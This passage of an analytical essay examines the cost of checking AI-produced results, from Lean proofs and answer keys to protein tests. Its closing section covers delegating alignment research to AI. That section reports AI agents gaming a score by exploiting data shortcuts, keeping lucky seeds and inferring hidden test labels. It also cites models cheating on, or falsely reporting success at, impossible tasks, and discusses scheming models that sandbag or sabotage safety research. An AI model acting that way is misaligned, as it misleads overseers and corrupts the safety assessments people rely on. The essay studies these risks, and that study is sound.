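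Checking a sample of claims measures the error rate but doesn't correct errors in the rest. If all claims are alike, checking each one has the same expected value, so a team should check either all of them or none, and the sample helps it decide which. With a perfect check, checking everything is worthwhile if the error rate *p* is above *v* ÷ *L*, where *v* is the cost of checking one claim and *L* is the loss from one false claim. Showing that *p* is lower than that takes a sample of 3*L* ÷ *v* claims with no errors, which costs 3*L* in total.

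Checking every claim in a batch of 10,000 at $10 each costs $100,000. If each false claim costs $400, the team can justify skipping the full check by finding no errors in a sample of 120 claims, which costs $1,200 to check. If each false claim costs $40,000, the sample would need 12,000 claims, more than the batch contains.

This is why sampling fails for rare, costly errors. Suppose the batch contains one false claim that would cost $1 million. A full check for $100,000 would be worth the money, but a sample of 300 would miss the false claim 97% of the time. The team would then correctly conclude that the error rate is below 1%, but still lose $1 million.

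Real claims differ, so a team can do better than choosing at random which ones to check. It can guess which claims are most likely to be false and which would do the most damage if they were, then prioritize those with the largest *p* · *d* · *L* relative to *v*. Checking a small random sample of the rest is still useful for testing those guesses.

### If checking becomes the scarce input

As *c* approaches zero, all that remains of the price of a sound claim is *v* ÷ (1 − *p*). Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this kind of asymmetry. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

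wage × feedback time ÷ experience

where feedback time is how long it takes for the truth about a result to emerge. That can be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment. A firm can safely automate a task if the machine is cheaper than a worker and verification costs less than the firm's budget for it. More computing power brings more tasks under the first limit and none under the second, so the amount of work that firms can automate but can't afford to verify keeps growing.

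Hiring more experienced experts may not make checks cheaper, because pay can rise faster than experience. Someone with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time, but at eight times the wage, the check would cost twice as much. Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to become rarer, because automation removes the junior work that trains them. They conclude that "rationing and sampling is inevitable" as AI produces more work than the available people can check.

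Much of this follows from leaving computing power out of the verification cost. In an extension, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* does let AI verify AI, which makes checking cheaper, but it then assumes that producer and checker share enough errors to cause serious harm. Shared errors are real, but how much they offset the benefit has to be measured, and the paper only sketches this part of the theory.

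The clearest counterexample comes from formal proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions directed a small group of agents for five weeks. They produced verified software, a verified compiler and a processor design that went to a chip manufacturer. No person reviewed the proofs. The project's log lists more than 250 caught errors, and no incorrect proof entered the record. In the model's terms, *v* was close to zero and *d* close to 100% for the proofs. Catalini and colleagues accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to verify, so the dispute is about how much other work can be put in that form.

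Outside mathematics, part of the work of checking may come from how scientists write. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that authors know which evidence and assumptions support each claim, but they write papers in prose, so every reader who wants to check a paper has to reconstruct that structure. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a graph that links claims to their evidence, assumptions and definitions.

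A blueprint saves time overall if it takes less time to make than all its readers together save. One that takes five hours to make and saves each checker an hour needs five checkers to break even, which is more than most papers get before publication. The author also has to do work that saves time for others. Ma has built a prototype, but the case for it is theoretical, with no measured savings. Ma doesn't expect better models to solve the problem by themselves, since paper mills can keep using unreliable ones and a better checker still has to examine each paper. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how firms buy and combine AI services, offers a more optimistic view of cases where verification is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it. That obstacle should shrink as the tools improve.

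Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will buy too little checking, because a firm bears only part of the harm from its errors. In the earlier example, if the firm bears a tenth of the $400 loss, the check costs it $14.50 but prevents only $3.20 of its own losses. The firm therefore skips the check, even though checking would have a net benefit of $17.50 to everyone together. It would also be willing to use unchecked output with an error rate of up to 71%.

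The same conflict can arise inside a firm. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. With their illustrative values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort, on a scale where the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. A worker who is bad at spotting errors does best by delegating without checking, and the success rate falls to 65%. A worker who is good at spotting errors delegates and checks, catches about 59% of the AI's errors, redoes those tasks and succeeds about 80% of the time.

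In this model, a worker's best choice can change abruptly. If manual work costs 1 unit, a worker just below a certain level of checking skill does everything by hand, and one just above it delegates everything. A small improvement in a tool could therefore suddenly change how much work gets a human check, so past behaviour may not reliably predict future behaviour.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) disputes the claim that firms always verify too little. In its model, owners pay for verification that makes their AI agents less inclined to chase a measurable score at the expense of useful work. If each firm's losses are separate, owners can buy slightly too much verification. The result changes when all firms share a risk, because verification then also makes losses less likely for everyone. In the model, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification helps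 even where adding verification on top of existing spending would not. Applied to research, that would mean running fewer experiments and checking more of them.

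## Judging fields by how cheaply results can be checked

A field can tolerate a higher error rate when its results are cheaper to check. Suppose a pipeline produces results for $10 each, a sound result is worth $20,000, and a perfect check removes the false ones. If the check costs $1, the pipeline pays for itself even when 99.9% of its results are false. If the check costs $10,000, the pipeline pays for itself only when fewer than half are false. The cost of real checks varies even more than this, from a calculation that anyone can redo in minutes to a clinical trial that takes years.

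### How a proof checker works

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can do most of the checking. Authors write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks them (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*).

Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly like the number and text types in programming, and a proof as an object of that type. For instance, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's kernel checks the steps of a proof by confirming that every object in it has the right type.

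People still have to check that the proof is complete. Lean's "sorry" keyword lets users skip a step and fill it in later, so a finished proof must not contain any. A text search can easily confirm this. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the system LeanMarathon formalised seven theorems from two papers on its own with no "sorry" left.

It is harder to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. The formal statement should be that for every number *n* there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the author forgets "larger than *n*", the primes 3 and 5 prove the statement for every *n*. Lean will accept that proof because it is valid, even though the original problem is still open.

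The amount people have to check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026, reportedly runs to about 17 million lines, more than anyone could read. But the hypothesis takes one sentence to state. People have to check that sentence and the definitions behind it, and Lean's kernel checks the rest.

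### Two Lean proofs that needed different amounts of human work

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It held that the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other is at most some polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and sides. This matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, because its textbook form moves along such edges.

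Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the disproof within days. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, she writes, "I have not looked at the proof," and says she believes the result because it has a Lean certificate.

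Huiberts used knowledge of the field to judge how much the result matters, because the certificate doesn't show that. Huiberts considers its practical relevance limited because the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions (a figure Huiberts got from an AI) and practical versions of the simplex method don't follow edges exactly. Other experts still want to understand the proof, and Kalai reports that a colleague is planning an online seminar to study it and related results.

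OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists took much more work to check, although it too came with a Lean proof. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof before its release. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 November that they were comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics and hoped to finish very soon. Their statement of 25 November reports the outcome.

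The formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak, because it did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. In their view, a computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

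The difference probably comes from the statements rather than the proofs. Stating the Hirsch conjecture requires only corners, edges and a way of counting them, whereas stating the Yang–Mills result requires defining a quantum field theory, which is hard to do correctly. A Lean proof therefore leaves the least human work in areas where the definitions are simple or already formalised.

Lean also can't check who deserves credit for a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a Lean-certified proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, a fluid's speed can become infinite when an outside force acts on it. Scientific American reported that the proof's certification "all but guarantees its correctness". It also reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had accused OpenAI of tackling the proof after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem.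 OpenAI denied this. According to Liu, people also disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

### From 700 problems to five new solutions

A correct proof can add nothing if someone has already published it. This happens often with the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them in scattered publications. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list that marks each problem as open or solved. Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), report finding published solutions to ten problems that the list had not marked as solved.

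In January 2026, Feng and colleagues published a study that used AI to work through 700 problems marked as open. The AI first screened the candidate answers, and human experts then judged what was left. *From Solvers to Research* gives the outcome:

| Stage | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as open and attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Resolved | 13 | 1.9% |
| Resolved by a solution already in the literature | 8 | 1.1% |
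| Resolved by a seemingly new solution | 5 | 0.7% |

Liu puts the number of new solutions at four. Either way, most of the 13 were listed as open only because nobody had updated the list. Even a new solution may not matter much. Liu writes that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős problems that AI solved around that time as low-hanging fruit. One of them, number 397, was a question from a 2012 test used to select China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

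A search with a 0.7% yield would be impractical if people had to examine every attempt. If an expert needed four hours per problem at $100 an hour, judging all 700 would cost $280,000, or $56,000 for each of the five new solutions. The automatic screen makes such a search affordable, although it may also discard correct answers. Experts then have to search the literature only for the few answers that pass, to see whether they are already known. A proof checker can't do this because it accepts any valid proof, whether or not it is new.

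### Proofs that no machine has checked

Most mathematicians and many AI systems write proofs in ordinary language. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 groups of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and according to Liu about half the manuscripts were unverified at release. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

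A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. As Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more within days. We can't calculate an error rate from these numbers because they include only mistakes found quickly.

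Liu describes OSVerify, an AI proof checker that Liu's collaborators developed. One agent divides a proof into parts and lists possible errors, and a second judges whether each is a false alarm, a minor error or a substantial one. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed.

The paper-level error rate in that small sample was 100%, but the main conclusions of all 11 papers survived revision. Mathematicians can often repair a faulty step because the theorem is true for other reasons. A paper-level error rate can therefore be much higher than the share of main results that are false.

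AI checkers for ordinary proofs are still far less reliable than Lean. Liu reports tests in which each method could reject at most 5% of correct solutions. The tests used a deliberately weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems at the edge of a checker's ability. On proofs of research-level lemmas, the methods caught these shares of the wrong ones:

| Method | Wrong proofs caught |
|---|---|
| One judgment by the model | 0% |
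| A vote among 16 judgments | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with specially trained second agent | 62.3% |

If half of all submitted proofs were wrong, about 72% of those accepted by the best of these methods would be correct. A newer model would do better, but a mathematician who wants to build on a theorem needs far more certainty than that.

Important results written in ordinary language therefore still take up experts' time. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, nine mathematicians verified the argument and, according to OpenAI, also wrote a companion paper to explain it.

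Some results are easy to check without Lean or a committee. The Jacobian conjecture said, roughly, that if a polynomial function passes a certain test on its derivatives, it never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026 Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5, found a function in three dimensions that passes the test but sends several points to the same place. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out that the function fits into a single social media post, which made it easy for other mathematicians to verify.

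### Calculations with an answer key

A calculation seems even easier to check than a proof, because the answer is a number that can be compared with the correct one. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents this way on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. When the solution was a formula, the team usually specified values for the quantities in it, so the agent had to return numbers and nobody had to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. GPT-6-Astra answered 49 of the 50 correctly, at an average cost of under $3.

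GPT-6-Astra's answers to several more problems first seemed wrong but turned out to be right. Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, which the experts then corrected.

As agents improve, a mismatch with the answer key becomes weaker evidence that the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent is wrong on 2% of problems, the key is wrong on 6%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 8% of problems, and in about three quarters of those cases the agent will be right and the key wrong. Somebody who trusted the key would estimate the agent's error rate at about 8%, four times the true rate.

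Rechecking only the disagreements can't find an error that the agent and the key share. Two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the key and the agents may not be fully independent.

Faulty answer keys are not unusual. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited an existing set of multiple-choice questions in atmospheric science and flagged 19 of the 67 templates used to generate the questions and answers.

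The multiple-choice format helped hide the problem. When models had to compute an answer by running code, removing the faulty templates raised their accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points. When they chose from four options, it raised accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, because a model could still pick the listed answer even if it was wrong. The format also hid the models' own mistakes, since some calculated a value that was far off and then chose the nearest option. Even without the faulty templates and after a correction for lucky guesses, multiple choice made the models look 12 to 27 points more accurate than their calculations were.

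Checking results against an answer key takes little work only because somebody has already solved the problem, and new research has no such key.

### When the test is an experiment

In laboratory science, unlike mathematics, predictions can be tested against nature, but the tests can be slow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap in many fields between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test. In drug discovery, AI can suggest large numbers of new molecules, but the clinical trials that show whether they work are expensive and take years.

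Some experiments can be run quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins designed with its GPT-6 models. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News, so roughly eight in nine failed. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a table of published results, but it is good enough for a team that can test designs in batches. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 26 of them gives a 95% chance of at least one success. At a hit rate of 1%, the team would need to test 299. Designs for a difficult target may all fail together, so a real project should plan to test more.

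The low hit rate does little harm as long as an accurate test removes the failures before anyone relies on them. If the test detects every design that binds but also passes 10% of those that don't, only about 55% of the designs that pass will bind.

A protein that binds its target is also a long way from being a useful drug. An 11% success rate would be ruinous if the first reliable test were a clinical trial.

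A test can be fast but its results hard to interpret, as they were at A-Lab, the robotic laboratory for inorganic compounds. In 2023 its team claimed to have made 41 new materials, but other chemists re-analysed the data and disputed that the materials were new. A-Lab had identified its powders by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal's atoms scatter X-rays into a characteristic pattern. A known compound whose atoms are arranged in a less orderly way can produce nearly the same pattern as the predicted new compound. The robots could make and measure samples quickly, but specialists had to judge what the measurements meant.

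### What makes a check cheap

| Result | What decides whether it is right | How an error can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | A short calculation | Hardly at all |
| Hirsch disproof | Lean | The formal statement could differ from the conjecture |
| Yang–Mills proof | Lean and five experts | The same, with much harder definitions |
| Proof in ordinary language | Expert readers or an AI checker | Everyone overlooks a faulty step |
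| Physics calculation | An answer key | The key is wrong |
| Protein design | A binding test | The test gives a false positive |
| New material | Interpretation of an X-ray pattern | A known compound looks like a new one |
| New drug | Clinical trials | The trial misses a rare or late side effect |

The cheapest checks give an answer that nobody needs to interpret. Lean, for example, either accepts a proof or rejects it. But two specialists can disagree about how to read an X-ray pattern, and each further opinion adds to the cost of checking.

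They also give quick feedback, which matters more for a pipeline than for a person because a pipeline can build on a false result faster. FARS produced nearly ten papers a day. If every new paper relied on the same false result, about ten papers would be affected if the error were found after a day, and about 7,000 if it were found after two years. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts had spread to only two other papers when the company withdrew them.

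The standard also has to come from outside the pipeline. OpenAI wrote the formal theorem meant to test its own Yang–Mills claim, and the committee found the theorem too weak. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5's check for missing experiments failed because it relied on the agent's own launch script. An outside standard can also be wrong, as the physics answer key was, but its errors are less likely to match the pipeline's.

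Finally, a check is cheap when errors show themselves, as a crash does and a plausible wrong number doesn't.

Few fields meet all these conditions throughout. Machine learning experiments are quick, but a wrong formula in one can go unnoticed. Clinical trials provide some of the most decisive evidence in medicine, but they are slow. Even within mathematics, checking a 100-page argument in English can take far more work than checking a Lean proof. It therefore makes more sense to set a tolerable error rate for each kind of result than for a whole field.

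### Whether verifying is easier than producing

People often say that verifying a result is easier than producing it, and some use this to argue for delegating alignment research to AI. The claim holds for the Jacobian counterexample. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find such a function, but anyone with the right software can check it in moments.

Lean proofs fit it too, but only because the producer does extra work. The proof about fluids with an outside force takes about 230,000 lines of Lean, which a person or an AI has to write before the kernel can check it. Writing formal proofs by hand was often too slow to be practical. AI agents now write them, so readers can check a result easily without doing that work.

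The slogan holds less well when a result comes without something like a Lean proof or a counterexample. GPT-6-Astra solved the physics problems for less than $3 each. Without an answer key, an expert might have to solve a problem again to check the answer, and an eight-hour day at $100 an hour costs $800, more than 250 times as much.

Part of the confusion is over whether people or machines produce the result. The five members of the Yang–Mills committee checked OpenAI's result in weeks, though they might not have been able to prove it themselves, so for people verifying was easier than producing. But the cost of a pipeline depends on how human checking compares with machine production, and Liu writes that verification has become the expensive step in mathematics.

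Confirming an error is usually easy once someone has pointed it out, but finding it can be hard. Liu cites research in which language models that failed to locate a mistake in an argument could often correct it once told where it was. Approving a paper is harder than confirming an error, because the checker has to be confident that no errors remain.

Sometimes producing a result twice is a cheap enough way to check it. GPT-6-Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of those 49. Running both agents on the whole set cost about $357. A team without an answer key could have accepted the answers on which the agents agreed and asked experts to check only the other four or so. No agent in the test solved the one problem that GPT-6-Astra got wrong. If both agents had given the same wrong answer to it, comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake.

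## Deciding whether to delegate alignment research to AI

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of it is ordinary machine-learning work, in which a team trains a model, measures how often it lies or cheats, changes the training and measures again. Other parts consist of arguments about systems that don't exist yet. A leading proposal is to have AI do most of both kinds of work, so that safety research can keep up with the research that makes AI more capable. Checking this work is hard, as it is in other fields, but the stakes are higher because a company may rely on the results to decide whether a powerful new model is safe to use.

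### From superalignment to current plans

OpenAI made the best-known version of the proposal in 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Leike explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team planned to train a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and have it work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The team had until mid-2027 and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured as of 2023. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, after both leaders left, but the idea survived.

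In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sketch how such a programme might run. At first, people set the targets, and agents write code and run experiments. Later, the agents also propose research directions and ways of measuring success, and people judge the results much as a funder judges the work it has paid for.

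Each generation of agents helps align the next. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, Bowkis and colleagues' term for an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps align its successor. One bad assessment can therefore corrupt all the later ones. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of passing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 18%.

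### Whether checking is easier than doing

Leike (2022) defended this approach in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, before the superalignment team existed. He argued that people only need an AI that speeds up alignment research, not a permanent solution to alignment, and that they can discard whatever they can't evaluate rigorously. This works if evaluating research takes much less effort than producing it, as Leike thinks is true in most areas of life. For example, people can tell who is winning a sports match without being able to play at that level, and can compare phones without being able to build one.

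His evidence from science is an experiment at the NeurIPS conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. He estimates that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 hours in total, for four reviews of three hours each. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject.

Agreement on 77% of papers is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. If two committees with that acceptance rate disagree on 23% of papers, each rejects 46% of the papers that the other accepts. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right. Twelve hours of reviewing evidently provides some real information about a paper, but not enough to decide whether a system is dangerous.

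Leike himself names two exceptions. Work designed to mislead the evaluator may be much harder to judge than honest work. Code that people don't dare to run may also be much harder to judge, because finding a hidden flaw by reading could take longer than writing the program again.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that verification is not easier than generation in general. He thinks people get the impression that it is from NP, a class of computational problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Verifying is almost certainly easier than solving within that class, but that is a much weaker claim. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop.

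Delegating research to AI requires a good supply of work that reviewers can check, even if they can't check everything. If an agent submits a program that the reviewer can't follow, the reviewer can send it back and ask for one that clearly stops running.

Reviewers can sometimes ask for work in a form that is easier to check, such as cleaner code or a proof in Lean. But there may be no form in which they could confirm that a model won't behave dangerously in any situation. Such a claim covers every situation, much as the claim that a program has no security holes covers every line of code. Ordinary peer review works because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one could be catastrophic, three hours of review would not be nearly enough.

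Leike also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would face the same problem, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else. This is a fair point against trusting human research without question, but it doesn't make an AI's research any easier to check.

### Work that experiments can settle and work they can't

The dispute depends a lot on which alignment research one has in mind. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay from 2025, distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them:

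- "Number go up" research has a clear score to improve, such as how often a model cheats on a test.
- Normal science relies on experiments that people have to interpret, as in biology or physics. Experts may disagree about what a result means, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments.
- Conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle it. People think, argue and come to a view.

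Carlsmith classes much of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it, because people have a good record of evaluating such work. He worries more about conceptual work, such as describing how a future system might go wrong or judging whether the evidence for its safety is sufficient. People persistently disagree about these questions, and even about which existing alignment research is good, so there is no agreed standard for matching the best human experts.

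He proposes automating the empirical part first and using it to improve the evaluation of the rest. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on how well AI-assisted reviewers judge difficult arguments, or study a model's internal workings to learn when to trust it. He concedes that such experiments are harder to run on questions that resemble conceptual alignment research, because nobody knows the correct answers. A method that works on questions with known answers might still fail on these, and it's hard to see how anyone would notice.

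When reviewers can't judge work directly, they can consider who produced it and how. A researcher has good reason to believe that a trusted colleague is trying to get things right. Carlsmith points out that evidence of such intent is harder to get for an AI, so reviewers have to judge the work itself more strictly.

He also separates two causes of bad research. An AI that isn't scheming can still tell reviewers what they want to hear, exploit a flaw in the scoring, or produce work that nobody knows how to assess. A scheming AI might deliberately do worse than it could, or sabotage the research. How often reviewers catch honest mistakes is weak evidence of how often they would catch deliberate ones, because honest mistakes turn up wherever the model is weak, while a saboteur would choose errors that are harmful and hard to find.

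Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. He thinks that if the first models capable of expert-level alignment research turn out to be schemers, the first response should be to look for another plan, such as slowing down.

### Honest errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues expect problems even if AIs are not scheming. They worry about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Physicists of the 19th century, for instance, widely believed in the luminiferous ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their mistakes safely, because a company that trusts a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

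People make errors in alignment research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's errors could be harder to spot. Developers train models on human approval, which discourages only the errors that people notice. An AI may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce far more research than people can read, and their arguments may eventually become too unfamiliar for people to follow.

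Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models misreport their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. Like the rates in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, these are for impossible tasks rather than ordinary research, though a difficult research problem can also turn out to be impossible.

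A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe model always passes a certain kind of test while a dangerous one passes half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case any model would pass. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 9%, and passing a thousand more tests of the same kind would barely reduce it.

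Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real assessment with this kind of structure. Its discussion of misalignment rests on eight claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of these particular models, and the results of alignment tests. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, several of the arguments could be weakened at once, because evidence about earlier models also comes partly from tests.

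Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for tasks that people can't judge reliably. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. The other is to break a hard judgment into easier ones, perhaps by having two AIs debate it. Neither solves the problem of shared assumptions, because somebody still has to work out how much the separate judgments depend on each other.

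The paper presents an argument and does not measure how often automated alignment research misleads people, but it suggests ways to do so. Researchers could give agents the early records of a finished project whose results are too recent to be in the training data, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusion. Or they could have non-experts judge AI research with AI help, on questions where an expert can check their verdicts. Until researchers run such tests at scale, nobody will know whether AI's undetected errors are a little worse than people's or much worse.

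### Nine Claude agents on one problem

There is more evidence on alignment research whose results can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn the task from those labels. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI smarter than themselves.

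The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*S* − *W*) ÷ (*C* − *W*)

*S* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak labels, *W* is the weak model's accuracy, and *C* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%, a strong model that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat responses, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. AI agents proposed their own methods, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

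The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they worked a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. At $100 an hour, their work would have cost around $11,000, so the agents performed better but were not cheaper. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, which let them tune their methods to the test data.

They used that freedom to game the score, in ways that nobody on the team had predicted. Wen and colleagues describe four kinds of gaming:

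- Agents found shortcuts in the data. In the maths dataset, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so there was no need to learn from the weak model.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- They worked out some of the hidden test labels from changes in their score.
- On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed neither the weak model's labels nor the strong model's judgment.

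Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The team disqualified the offending entries it detected, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). We don't know how many the team missed.

The best method also worked on datasets that the agents hadn't used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. This is good evidence that it didn't just rely on quirks of the original datasets. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse.

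One of the agents' methods then failed on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. In a test with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the failure is weaker evidence about the best method than a reader of the summary would think. The team suspects that it implemented the method poorly for this model, and notes that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were working with.

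Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than devising them would have. This supports Leike, a co-author of the paper. But the problem was unusually easy to check because the team already had the correct labels, which people don't have when they supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Anthropic chose the problem for its objective score and cautions that most alignment problems are messier. It expects the main bottleneck to shift from generating ideas to evaluating them.

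### Errors in interpretability research

Interpretability research is messier than the weak-to-strong problem but still relies on experiments. In its mechanistic branch, researchers try to find which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. They call a set of parts that together do one job a circuit.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, audited 30 pieces of research. Ten were AI agents' replications of published studies, ten were AI agents' explorations of open questions, and ten were human researchers' code and papers. Another agent, built on Claude Code, read each report, reran the code and checked the work against a checklist. It also tested whether the findings held for new data or a different model.

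More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the evidence supports the claims. These failures are less serious than the rates suggest, because a missing software package or significance test counts as a failure. Human-written projects had such problems too.

Some errors did affect the conclusions. In one project, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit it had found, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%. In another, disabling the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as disabling random parts of the network. In a third, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it came from only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72, so the shortcut made the result look worse.

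Human experts went through the same checklist, one expert per project, and found 87 problems. The auditing agent caught 67 of these (77%) and reported another 51 that the experts had missed. If the agent caught 77% of all the problems, there would be about 153 in total, including 15 that neither the experts nor the agent found. This estimate is rough because some of the 51 came from different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant. It is also probably too low if the experts and the agent tend to miss the same problems.

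One of the problems that only a person caught was a misattribution. A project reported an average effect of +0.13 for a neuron across a whole task, but the number came from the translation part alone.

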